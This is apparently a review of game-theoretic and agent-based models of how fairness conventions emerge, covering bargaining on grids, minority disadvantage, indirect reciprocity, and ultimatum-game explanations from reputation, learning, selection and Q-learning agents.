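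In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) scattered 100 agents, each with one of two labels, over a 10-by-10 grid, where each agent bargained with its eight neighbours. They also simplified the decision rule, so that an agent replied only to the most frequent demand it remembered. For example, an agent that remembers four demands of 30, three of 50 and three of 70 will ask for 70, which earns 28 on average, although asking for 50 would earn 35.

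Bargaining with neighbours on a grid does not guarantee equal shares. All the outcomes of the original model appeared again, and conventions that treated the two labels differently became more common. Agents with the same label could also split into communities with different conventions. Agents on the border between two communities kept changing their demands, which stopped either convention from spreading.

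### Unequal work and unequal pay

An unequal division might be fair if the side that gets more has also done more. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether groups learn to reward work this way. In their game, two players first choose whether to shirk, work or toil on a joint project. A player keeps 6 units of private benefit by shirking, 5 by working and 4 by toiling. The project fails if both shirk, or if one shirks and the other merely works. If it succeeds, it produces 10 units, which the players divide by each demanding 4, 5 or 6.

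Two equally able groups started from 100 million random mixtures of strategies, and successful strategies spread within each group. In a second version, players could base their demand on how hard their partner had worked.

| Convention between the groups | Fixed demands | Demands that depend on the partner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal work, equal pay | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| More work, more pay | 11.4% | 3.0% |
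| Equal work, unequal pay | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| More work, equal pay | 33.4% | 46.2% |
| More work, less pay | 18.6% | 5.8% |

Only the first two conventions reward equal contributions equally, and they account for 31 per cent of cases when demands are fixed. Letting players respond to their partner's work helps less than one might expect. If one group always asks for 5, a partner who has worked hard gains nothing by asking for 6, because the demands are incompatible. The remaining 9 per cent of cases in the second version are mixtures that mostly reward harder work.

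Changing the payoffs in the first version never raised the share of equitable outcomes above 44 per cent. With 10 agents who replied to their last 10 memories and could respond to a partner's work, the share was 51 per cent. The labels again account for much of the inequality. In a single unlabelled population, equal work for equal pay evolved 60 per cent of the time. In another 27 per cent of cases, everyone asked for half of the product while some shirked and others toiled, but all had the same expected payoff. With two groups, players can use the label to settle who should toil, which avoids failed projects and wasted effort but also allows one group to do more of the work permanently.

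### Why a smaller group can lose out

Bruner found that a difference in group size can make one group more likely to take the larger share. In the 4/5/6 game, equally large groups reached an equal split in nearly 60 per cent of simulations, and either group was equally likely to dominate in the rest. When the minority made up 1 per cent of the population, it ended up asking for 4 while the majority asked for 6 in about 62 per cent of simulations, and the reverse happened in less than 7 per cent.

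This happens because the minority learns faster than the majority. Minority members meet the majority constantly, so their payoffs depend heavily on how they treat it. Majority members rarely meet the minority and adapt to it slowly. Against a partner who is equally likely to ask for 4, 5 or 6, asking for 4 earns 4, asking for 5 averages 3.3 and asking for 6 averages 2. The minority therefore quickly learns to ask for 4, and the majority gradually learns to take advantage of this. Researchers call this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar advantage for slowly evolving species in biology.

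A minority is just as likely to end up with the worse convention when people spend more time with their own group. If the minority is 20 per cent of the population, its members meet the other group four times as often as majority members do, and the ratio stays at four to one when both sides avoid a fifth of these encounters. The minority loses less often in total, because it has fewer unequal encounters.

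Bruner found no such effect when agents responded to the other group's overall behaviour and the same proportion of each group updated at a time. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) found the effect again among agents who respond to their own memories, as in the model of Axtell and colleagues. In a population of 18 majority and 2 minority agents, a minority member meets the other group nine times as often as a majority member does, so its memories of that group fill up and change much faster.

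The size of the possible demands determines which side benefits. If the low demand is L and the high demand is 10 − L, then against random demands the low one earns L and the high one averages (10 − L)/3. The low demand therefore does better only if L is above 2.5. In line with this, O'Connor found that the minority was worse off when L was 3, 4 or 4.5 and slightly better off when L was 1 or 2. Fast learners gain if they first learn to ask for more.

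Several realistic changes shift the advantage back to the majority. Risk-averse agents prefer the safe demand, so with L = 2 the minority goes from advantaged to disadvantaged. Initial suspicion also favours the majority. With L = 3 and a 90 per cent majority, when O'Connor made agents more likely to make a high demand when first meeting the other group, the share of runs in which the majority ended up dominant rose from 20 to about 85 per cent. On networks, minority members have more links to the other group on average, which also tends to put them at a disadvantage.

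### How general is the effect?

The outcome also depends on the game. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. When Bruner simulated this game with a 5 per cent minority, the groups settled on the minority's preferred place in over 64 per cent of cases.

*Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) examined the hawk-dove game, in which aggression can cause actual losses. Two doves share a resource, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks share it but also lose something by fighting. In simulations with 200 agents, majorities tended to dominate when the losses from fighting were large, and minorities when they were small. A greater initial tendency to fight favoured majorities, much like the suspicion in O'Connor's model.

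In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019), 112 participants in 14 trials bargained repeatedly for real money in groups that differed only in size. Minority members earned less on average, and the difference developed as the participants learned. This is some evidence that the mechanism can operate among humans, though it doesn't establish how existing discrimination arose.

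Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, is more sceptical, arguing that the models get no strong support from their resemblance to real societies, empirical tests or their value as possible explanations. Bruner claims only that group size by itself could produce a disadvantage, which the simulations support, but they don't establish a general rule that minorities lose, since fairly small changes to the payoffs can reverse the result.

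### Reputation between groups

Labels can also influence whether agents help each other at all. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a reputation for treating others well, even if the two have never met. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied this in a population in which one group made up 90 per cent. A donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. The donor knows whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad and whether the two of them belong to the same group.

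An observer then gives the donor a new reputation according to a fixed rule, called a social norm. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under four well-known norms.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
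| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

The observer may apply one norm within groups and another between them, which gives 256 combinations. Smit and Santos checked each combination with every pair of strategies the two groups could use, 65,536 cases in all, and looked for those in which no rare alternative strategy could do better in either group. They measured cooperation by how often donors help, and fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's.

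The cases with the highest cooperation and fairness all used stern judging or simple standing both within and between groups. The two norms did not have to match, so a rule that judged dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups could still lead to fair cooperation. Other rules that made this distinction supported a stable state in which majority members helped only each other and minority members helped nobody.

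If the majority never helps anyone, minority members cannot sustain cooperation even among themselves. Helping a fellow member improves a donor's reputation only until its next turn as donor, and before then it can expect to be a recipient about once. Only one potential donor in ten belongs to the minority, so by a rough calculation, a donor that gives up 1 to help gets back at most about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The same calculation for the majority gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so majority members can go on helping each other even if the minority never helps.

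Agents may fail to learn a stable pattern of cooperation even when one exists. Smit and Santos tested this with 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, using a learning rate of 0.1 and a 10 per cent exploration rate. Each agent learned separate values for helping and refusing, depending on the recipient's reputation and group. When an agent received help, it credited that help to its own most recent action as a donor, so it could learn that helping brings later benefits. They ran each setting 50 times, with 250,000 interactions per run.

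Some norms that supported fair cooperation in theory produced less cooperation, less fairness or both among the learners, even when recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up. Stern judging and its close variants came closest to the theoretical results. Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict norm. Under simple standing, an agent can keep a good reputation by helping everyone, while under stern judging it must also refuse help to agents with bad reputations. When recipients gained less relative to what helpers gave up, success even under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents were initially inclined to help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, whatever their group.

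## How can generous offers evolve in the ultimatum game?

In the demand game, a greedy player risks getting nothing if the players' demands clash. In the ultimatum game, a greedy proposer runs that risk only if responders are willing to reject low offers, which costs them money. Explaining generous offers therefore requires explaining why responders who turn money down don't die out.

### Why copying success favours small offers

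Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, reduced the game to two possible offers, one low and one high. Suppose these are 10 and 40 points out of 100. Stingy players offer 10 and accept anything. Lenient players offer 40 but accept 10. Strict players offer 40 and reject 10. Players who offer 10 but reject it soon die out. The table gives the row player's total after two players play twice, swapping roles.

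| | Against stingy | Against lenient | Against strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stingy** | 100 | 130 | 40 |
| **Lenient** | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| **Strict** | 60 | 100 | 100 |

If everyone is lenient or strict, everyone earns 100, because nobody makes a low offer for others to reject. A stingy newcomer earns more than 100 only if over two thirds of the others are lenient. Below that level, stingy newcomers die out, but until they do, strict players earn 10 less from each of them than lenient players do. Strict players therefore become slightly rarer each time a few stingy newcomers appear, and chance can also make them rarer. Once lenient players pass two thirds, stingy players take over. Reversing this is much harder, because a lone strict player among stingy ones earns 60 while the stingy players earn 100.

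In a mixture of only stingy and strict players, the strict ones take over if they start out as more than 40 per cent of the population. But their dominance doesn't last, because lenient players can then enter the population without any loss.

### A reputation for refusing

Nowak and colleagues then let proposers sometimes find out that a responder has accepted low offers. Suppose this lowers the average high offer to a lenient or stingy player from 40 to 30. When a strict and a lenient player meet, the strict one now earns 110 and the lenient one 90, so lenient players no longer spread among strict ones. Any reduction, however small, has this effect. The reduction also makes strict players harder to displace, because stingy players must now make up more than 70 per cent of a mixture with strict ones to take over, up from 60 per cent.

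The full model allowed any offer and any minimum acceptable offer. In a population of 100, each player acted about 50 times per generation in each role, and successful players left more offspring, which inherited their strategies with small changes. A fraction w of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried a little less. When w was zero, offers and minimum demands both fell close to zero. As w rose, both approached half, with demands slightly below offers, and this did not require the same two players to meet more than once.

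The model does a better job of explaining why rejection benefits responders than why offers stop at half. Nowak and colleagues excluded any player who would demand more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. They report that without this rule, proposers who knew responders' demands perfectly would end up offering almost everything. With that much information, the responder in effect makes the offer, and the rule keeps it from taking nearly everything.

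### Responders who learn slowly

Rejection can also survive without any benefit to the responder, if learning removes it too slowly. In Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, separate populations of proposers and responders divide a pie of 40 units. Some agents confuse the game with another one and choose at random. The replicator equation for each population then becomes

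$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1-\delta)\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f) + \delta\,(\theta_i - x_i)$$

where δ is the fraction of confused agents and θ_i is the probability that a confused agent picks strategy i. Gale and colleagues started with every strategy equally common and varied δ for each population.

| Confusion among responders, relative to proposers | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much, or more | 9 |
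| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

The ratio matters far more than the amount of confusion. The pattern is the same whether one agent in ten or one in ten thousand is confused.

A smaller version of the game shows why. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it, and nothing to either if not. High offers are the better choice as long as fewer than two thirds of responders accept low ones. Confused proposers keep making low offers, which teaches responders to accept them, while confused responders pull their population towards an even mix of acceptance and rejection. If a fraction y accepts low offers, these two forces balance when

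$$\frac{\delta_{\text{responders}}}{\delta_{\text{proposers}}} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}$$

For y between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. So in this small game, high offers survive only if responders are confused at least about 5.8 times as often as proposers.

Gale and colleagues expect responders to be more confused than proposers because people pay less attention when little is at stake. A responder who rejects an offer of 1 loses only 1, while the proposer loses 39. When Gale and colleagues made confusion depend on the stakes in the full game, responders ended up two to three and a half times as confused as proposers, and the final offer was 9 under all 16 settings they report.

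The result depends on what confused responders do. If the proposer's payoff from an accepted low offer rises from 3 to 5 in the small game, a low offer averages 2.5 against an even mix of responders. That is more than the certain 2 from a high offer, and high offers disappear at any ratio of confusion. The starting point also matters, since offers end at the minimum if all responders begin by accepting anything.

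Even where the mechanism works, it produces offers of 20 to 25 per cent, about half of what people offer. Gale and colleagues warn against taking the exact number seriously. They suggest that people come to the laboratory with habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power, and that learning starts from those habits.

### Reinforcement that slows down

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) replaced imitation with payoff reinforcement. They used the same basic rule of accumulating weights as Freeborn's bargaining simulations. In their simplified game, the proposer keeps between 1 and 9 of 10 units, and the weights initially add up to 10.

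Proposers learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them. A responder who accepts an offer of 1 adds only 1 to the weight on that choice, barely more than the 0 it would add by refusing. A proposer who keeps 6 adds 6, while one who tries to keep 9 and is refused adds nothing. Low offers soon become rare, so responders have few chances to learn that accepting them earns more than refusing.

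Learning also slows as the weights grow. After 1,000 successful rounds of keeping 6, a proposer's weights total about 6,000, so even a payoff of 9 shifts its choice probabilities by about 0.15 percentage points.

Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations from random starting weights, each for 100,000 rounds. In one version, very rare strategies disappeared for good. Proposers most often settled on keeping 6, and they mainly kept 9 in only 5 runs. In another version, agents occasionally tried neighbouring strategies and slowly forgot old payoffs. Proposers then mainly kept 8 in 80 runs and 9 in 12. All five runs that continued to a million rounds ended with proposers keeping 9. The versions differed little until about round 10,000, far beyond the length of any laboratory experiment. Moderate offers can therefore last a very long time even when learning eventually leads proposers away from them.

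Starting tendencies determine much of what happens in the meantime. Roth and Erev based those in their simulations on the first two rounds of experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, in which each participant played ten rounds against different opponents. In every country the most common first proposal was an equal split. By the tenth round, the most common share for the proposer was 60 per cent in Israel and 55 or 60 per cent in Japan, but still half in Slovenia and the United States. In the simulations, the most common share moved from 5 to 6 by about round 4 with Israeli starting weights, but usually stayed at 5 for over 1,000 rounds with Slovenian weights.

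The model therefore explains how the countries diverged, but it assumes the initial generosity. It also partly assumes the willingness to reject, since the starting weights for responders come from people who were already turning offers down.

### Copying with errors

Stingy players win in the imitation model because higher earners always spread. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues relaxed this assumption in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In their population of 100, everyone plays everyone else. One random agent then copies another, chosen with probability proportional to e^(wπ), where π is the copied agent's average payoff and w is the strength of selection. An agent earning 0.6 is about 22 per cent more likely to be copied than one earning 0.4 when w is 1, and more than seven times as likely when w is 10. With probability u, the agent mutates, adopting a random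 strategy instead of copying.

When mutation is rare, at most two strategies are usually present at once, and success depends on outearning the other. Suppose the total is 100, and one player offers and demands 40 while another offers and demands 30. The second accepts the first's offer, which gives the first 60 and the second 40. The first rejects the second's offer, giving up 30 but depriving its rival of 70. Higher demands outperform more rivals in this way, but by a smaller margin, and the best compromise is to offer and demand one third. Similar logic favours rejection in any very small group. Nowak and colleagues note that in a group of N, players do better by rejecting offers below 1/N of the total, which is a fifth among five players but only a hundredth among a hundred.

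When mutation is frequent, players face a population that contains every possible strategy. An offer p is then accepted with probability p and leaves the proposer 1 − p, so offering half maximizes the proposer's expected payoff. Responders do best by accepting every offer, because in a large population, rejecting one member's offer gives the responder no advantage over the others.

Between these extremes, the most common strategy under very weak selection has

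$$p = \frac{1+Nu}{4+2Nu}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2+Nu}$$

where q is the smallest acceptable offer and Nu, the population size times the mutation rate, is above 1. If Nu is 3, the favoured strategy offers 40 per cent and demands 20.

Rand and colleagues report that the most common strategy under weak selection is fair. They argue that randomness alone could pull the averages towards half, but would not make a fair strategy the most common. When selection is strong, the population still ends up with minimal offers.

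Many combinations of w and u gave average offers of 30 to 50 per cent and average demands of 20 to 35 per cent, the ranges in which most human averages fall. These ranges are wide and both parameters are free, so the agreement is only modest support. The simulated offers also vary more than people's do and sometimes exceed half. The formulas are more restrictive, because together they imply that the offer p equals (1 − q)/2, where q is the demand. For a demand of 27.1 per cent, the human average in the pooled data of Schank and Miller, they give an offer of about 36.5 per cent, but people in those data offered 41.5 per cent on average. This comparison is rough, because the formulas describe the most common strategy and the data are averages.

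Rand and colleagues also tested two predictions on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Those who found it harder to tell who in their daily life was successful, a stand-in for weaker selection, offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions unreliable, a stand-in for frequent mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the theory, but each is a correlation based on one survey question, and people who answer that question differently may differ in other ways too.

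Weak selection may not be unusual. Zheng and colleagues describe experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than what others earned, and such copying depends only loosely on success.

### Neighbours and rivals

The models so far pair players at random. *The spatial ultimatum game* (Page, Nowak and Sigmund, 2000) instead considers players with fixed neighbours. *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024) lists such work among models in which offers and demands depend on the shape of the network.

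The payoffs from the two-offer game suggest how location could help generous offers spread. Suppose each player on a grid plays eight neighbours. A strict player on a straight border with stingy players has five strict neighbours and three stingy ones, and earns 5 × 100 + 3 × 60 = 680. The stingy player opposite earns 5 × 100 + 3 × 40 = 620. If players tend to copy a neighbour who earns more, strict play spreads. At a border between lenient and stingy players, the stingy player earns 890 and the lenient one 710. A stingy cluster can therefore spread through lenient players and still shrink when it reaches strict ones.

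Competition for partners can change offers much more. In a market game that Roth and Erev also modelled, several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object, and the seller can accept or reject the highest bid. By the tenth round, almost 40 to over 70 per cent of bids, depending on which of the four countries the game was played in, were at the highest feasible prices, which left the buyers nearly nothing. The simulated buyers also learned to bid this high, whatever their starting weights. A buyer who bids low immediately loses to a rival, so buyers learn to bid high whether or not the seller is willing to refuse low bids.

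With several responders and one proposer, the advantage shifts to the proposer, and the subgame-perfect offer is zero. Krakovská and colleagues have both proposers and responders compete. Each proposer announces an offer, and each responder then picks one proposer without knowing what the other responders will choose. If several responders pick the same proposer, a lottery decides who gets the offer. A proposer whom nobody picks gets nothing.

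With two players on each side, both proposers offer half in equilibrium. Responders who choose the higher offer are more likely to end up in the lottery, so they sometimes choose the lower one. If the offers are 50 and 40, each responder picks the lower one with probability 1/3. The proposer offering 40 therefore attracts at least one responder with probability 5/9 and earns 60 × 5/9, or about 33, on average. If it matched its rival's offer of 50, it would attract someone three times in four and earn 37.5. If it offered 60, it would earn only about 35. For very large markets, Krakovská and colleagues derive two candidates for a fair share, 31.8 and 36.8 per cent.

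This explains generous offers among players who can choose partners, but not why a responder with only one proposer would refuse an offer of 20 per cent, unless people carry over habits from markets with partner choice.

### Telling the explanations apart

The mechanisms differ most in how they account for rejection.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Why responders go on rejecting |
|---|---|---|
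| Reputation | Later proposers hear of accepted deals | Refusing brings better offers later |
| Unequal confusion | Responders err more often, and many of those who err reject | Refusing costs too little for learning to remove it |
| Reinforcement | Some initial willingness to reject | Low offers become rare before responders learn to accept them |
| Weak selection, rare mutation | Success is hard to judge, and few strategies coexist | Refusing costs the proposer more than the responder |
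| Weak selection, frequent mutation | Responders are unpredictable | They have no reason to |
| Competition among proposers | Responders can go elsewhere | They rarely need to |

The gap between offers and demands helps distinguish these models. People demand far less than they offer, but in the reputation model demands end up only slightly below offers. Weak selection with a moderate mutation rate produces a gap of about the right size. In Gale and colleagues' model, responders also accept various amounts below the usual offer, but that offer is lower than people's.

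If reputation causes generous offers, anonymity should greatly reduce them, because offers in the model return to the minimum when nobody hears about past deals. People also make generous offers in anonymous experiments, so reputation can explain those offers only through habits formed elsewhere. Such habits should weaken with practice. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that experienced players made lower offers, which suggests that they do, but ten rounds are too few to show where the decline would stop.

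Once Gale and colleagues' populations settle, proposers almost never make an offer that responders refuse, while people in the pooled experiments rejected about 16 per cent of offers. Gale and colleagues, like Roth and Erev, conclude that most laboratory data come from people who are still learning.

The best-shot game offers a sharper test. Two players fund a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for the good and earns $0.42. The second player could refuse, leaving both with nothing. A fixed dislike of earning less than others would cause this refusal at almost the same strength needed to make a responder reject a 10 per cent offer in the ultimatum game. Yet by the tenth round, the equilibrium was the most common outcome in the experiments that Roth and Erev analysed,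 and their simulated first players also learned to contribute nothing.

Gale and colleagues attribute the difference to how many second players must refuse before the first player changes behaviour. In their small ultimatum game, high offers earn more than low ones once a third of responders would reject low offers. In the corresponding best-shot game, about 89 per cent of second players would have to refuse before the first player did better by contributing, and neither confusion nor slow learning produces that much refusal.

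## When does a Q-learning agent offer half?

Roth and Erev's reinforcement learners consider only the payoffs they have already received. A Q-learner also estimates a move's future rewards, so it could learn to reject a low offer now to get better offers later. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired two Q-learners in the ultimatum game, each maximising only its own reward. The agents usually settled on equal shares if they learned slowly and weighted future rewards heavily.

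### Two agents and nine situations

In each round, the proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of a pie of size 1. Without seeing the offer, the responder chooses a threshold, the smallest share it will accept, from the same three values. The agents swap roles after every round. Each agent has one Q-table for proposing and another for responding. Both tables have nine rows, one for each combination of offer and threshold in the previous round. The entries start at random values between 0 and 1, and the exploration rate is 1 per cent.

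Backward induction predicts that the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder's acceptance threshold is 0.3. But each of the three possible offers is a Nash equilibrium of a single round when it matches the responder's threshold, so the equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they learn. Offering 0.5 to a responder who would accept 0.3 is not an equilibrium, because the proposer could offer less and keep more.

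### Slow learning and a long view

Zheng and colleagues ran 100 pairs of agents for each combination of learning rate α and discount factor γ, and recorded their choices after 100 million rounds. Where α was small and γ large, most offers and acceptance thresholds were 0.5. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, these made up about 80 to 85 per cent of choices, and nearly all the rest were 0.3. At other combinations, agents mostly offered and accepted 0.3. Offers of 0.8 were common only among agents with a large α and a small γ.

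The table describes four of these combinations, which Zheng and colleagues examined in more detail with a higher exploration rate of 10 per cent.

| α | γ | Typical play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5, otherwise 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable, often with half offered to responders who would take 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and offers are close to random |

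Fairness fails for different reasons in the last three rows. With γ = 0.1, responders give later offers so little weight that better ones can't make up for the loss from a refusal. With α = 0.9, each new experience replaces nine tenths of the old estimate, so a single accident can reverse a preference. After a round in which both agents chose 0.3, the pair moved to an offer of half about 47 per cent of the time, although the responder would still have accepted 0.3. When agents are both forgetful and short-sighted, responders choose whatever brings an immediate deal, and proposers form almost no preference among offers because all of them succeed.

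### How pairs settle

Offering half has an advantage at the start, when responders' thresholds are still random. An offer of 0.3 is then accepted one time in three and earns the proposer 0.23 on average. An offer of 0.5 earns 0.33 on average, and an offer of 0.8 is always accepted but earns only 0.2. Responders do best at first with the lowest threshold, because it never makes them refuse an offer.

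In the first phase, responders stop using the threshold of 0.8, which leads to the most refusals. Proposers then stop offering 0.8, since smaller offers also succeed and leave them with more. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every deal goes through, and three combinations remain: offer and threshold both at 0.3, both at 0.5, or an offer of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3.

In the second phase, proposers discover that the lenient responders will accept less, and lower their offers to 0.3. Some responders then try a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer raises its offer, both agents earn from equal shares and keep to them. If it doesn't, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. A fair pair can also move to 0.3 if the responder lowers its threshold by chance and the proposer responds by offering less. In the end nearly all pairs settle on either 0.5 or 0.3, and exploration rarely changes this. The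 figure of 80 to 85 per cent therefore mostly reflects how many pairs settled on half, and does not mean that a typical agent offers half in five rounds out of six.

This takes far longer than any laboratory experiment. Zheng and colleagues still saw pairs moving between the remaining combinations between about round 90,000 and round 2 million.

### Why a settled proposer ignores a refusal

If a proposer with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 offers 0.3 in every round and its partner always accepts, it keeps 0.7 each time, and its Q-value for that offer settles at 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7. If it offered half in every round instead, its Q-value for offering half would settle at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. These values count only what the agent earns as a proposer, as in the derivation by Zheng and colleagues.

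Now suppose the responder happens to try a threshold of 0.5 and refuses. The proposer earns nothing in this round, and if it offers half from the next round on, it can expect 5 from then. The entry for the low offer becomes

$$0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 5) = 6.75$$

This is still well above 5, so the proposer will offer 0.3 again the next time both agents have just chosen 0.3.

A single refusal matters more if the learning rate is higher. The proposer is indifferent when the reduced entry for the low offer equals the entry for half. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives

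$$0.7(1-\alpha) + 0.5\,\alpha\gamma = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{0.2}{0.7 - 0.5\gamma}$$

One refusal makes the proposer switch to half only above this line, which is at α = 0.8 when γ = 0.9. With α = 0.9, the same refusal would lower the entry from 7 to 4.75, and the proposer would switch.

Equal shares dominate far below the line, even though proposers give in easily above it. There, a proposer raises its offer after an accidental refusal even if the responder goes straight back to accepting 0.3. The pair then keeps returning to the combination that isn't an equilibrium, in which the proposer gives away more than it has to. In the simulations, the region where this combination is common matches the line well, except when γ is close to 1.

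The line therefore explains why forgetful proposers are unstable, but not where play changes from fair to low. Nearly all play was fair at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.96, while fair and low play were equally common at α = 0.12 and γ = 0.6. Both settings are well below the line, which is at α = 0.91 when γ = 0.96 and at α = 0.5 when γ = 0.6.

The calculation also overstates how much a refusal affects a pair that stays in low play. It assumes that the proposer offers half afterwards, which could lead the pair straight into fair play. If low play resumes in the next round, the proposer can still expect 7 from then on, and the refusal lowers the entry only to 6.93. Repeated accidental refusals could never bring it below 6.3, because each one only delays the profitable deals by a round.

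Early in learning, the entries are small and differ mostly by chance. Suppose the entry for offering 0.3 is 0.60, the entry for offering half is 0.58, and the highest entry in the next row is 0.60. One successful offer of half raises its entry to about 0.63, so the proposer now prefers to offer half. The outcome depends heavily on this period, while the gap between the two entries is still small.

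### When refusing pays

Zheng and colleagues could not derive a similar boundary for the responder. If a proposer in low play happens to offer half, the responder earns more without changing its threshold, so the accident gives it no reason to demand more. To get better offers, the responder first has to refuse low ones and lose the payoff from them.

A rough calculation shows when refusing a low offer can be worthwhile. A responder that always accepts a low offer l expects l / (1 − γ) in total. If it refuses k times in a row and the proposer then offers half permanently, it expects γ^k × 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is more if γ^k is greater than 2l. Even a single refusal is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.6 for a low offer of 0.3, or above 0.8 for a low offer of 0.4. With a low offer of 0.3 and α = 0.12, Zheng and colleagues found fair and low play equally common at γ = 0.6. When they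 changed the options to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, equal shares required a larger γ, as the calculation suggests, and also a smaller α.

The same calculation fits how the results change with the size of the low offer. The table uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The middle column gives the simulation results, and the last column gives the values calculated from the formula.

| Low offer | Share of fair choices | Most refusals worth making |
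|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nearly 100% | 15 |
| 0.25 | About 80% | 6 |
| 0.30 | About 80–85% | 4 |
| 0.45 | About 50% | 0 |

At 0.45, a single refusal would only break even. Equal shares still emerge in about half of cases, because agents have little reason to abandon them once both have adopted them. The size of the generous offer hardly matters, since agents give it up early. They take longer to give it up only when it is close to half, which slightly favours low play.

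Foresight also helps a fair pair stay fair. In the model of Nowak and colleagues without reputation, lenient players could spread among strict ones because leniency did not lower their payoff. Here the proposer can see the responder's last threshold. If a responder lowers its threshold to 0.3 for one round, it still receives half in that round, but the proposer may offer 0.3 in the next. Even if the pair then returns to equal shares, the responder loses 0.2 in that next round, or 0.18 when discounted to the round in which it lowered its threshold. Late in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, fair pairs occasionally went through a lenient round and then a low offer before returning to half.

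They compare their results with experiments in which people often reject very low offers and generally accept offers above 45 per cent, but the results match only partly. When the low offer is 0.45, about half of responders learn a threshold of 0.5, so they would refuse an offer of 45 per cent.

### Repetition and memory

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agents' pursuit of reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation or population structure. None of their agents dislikes inequality or copies a successful neighbour. But the same two agents meet millions of times and remember the last round, so a refusal can influence later offers.

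A comparison by the same research group shows that the result depends heavily on memory. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies agents with an added reward for equal payoffs, but also reports results for agents rewarded only for their own payoff. With fixed roles and both agents remembering the last offer and threshold, about 85 per cent of choices were fair. When the proposer remembered only its own last offer, both agents almost always chose 0.3. Such a proposer uses the same row of its table whether the responder has just accepted or refused, so it cannot learn to make a different offer after a refusal.

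Repetition can support equal shares even among agents that do not learn. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) model populations in which successful strategies reproduce. Each offer or demand is either half or a small amount, and players can respond to the other side's last move. In a single round, equal division is not evolutionarily stable, meaning it cannot resist a small number of newcomers with unfair strategies. In the repeated game, one fair population consists of proposers who offer whatever the responder last demanded and responders who always demand half. It can resist newcomers who always offer and demand the small amount, however long the game lasts. It is less resistant to other unfair newcomers, such as responders who demand only what the proposer last offered.

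In the simulations of Mandal and colleagues with large populations and strong selection, play became less fair when the game was expected to last longer, whereas Q-learners need a high discount factor to become fair. The difference comes from how long responders hold out. Suppose a responder first demands half and then demands whatever the proposer last offered. A proposer that always offers 0.05 gets nothing in the first round but keeps 0.95 in every later one, while a proposer that always offers half keeps 0.5 every round. If another round follows with probability δ, offering 0.05 earns more on average when 0.95δ exceeds 0.5, or when δ is above about 0.53. This responder gives in after one refusal, however long the game is likely to last, but a Q-learning responder with a high discount factor can gain from refusing several times.

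### Roles and neighbours

In the main simulations, two agents take turns proposing, so if they always offer and accept 0.3 of the pie, each averages half and neither exploits the other over time. With fixed roles, the same behavior permanently gives one agent 0.7 and the other 0.3. Rotating roles also make the effect of a refusal harder to interpret, because the agent that refuses makes the next offer.

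Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with fixed roles and with roles drawn at random. In both versions, fair play became less common as the low offer increased, much as it did with rotating roles. The fixed-role result matters more because it shows that equal division can emerge even when one side would gain from low play in every round.

They also placed 50 agents along a line, where each played with its two nearest neighbours. Agents again chose the fair option more than 80 per cent of the time. However, each agent kept a separate Q-table for each neighbour, so each link was close to a separate two-player game. The result is therefore only weak evidence about larger populations, in which an agent may have to treat many partners alike or bargain with strangers.

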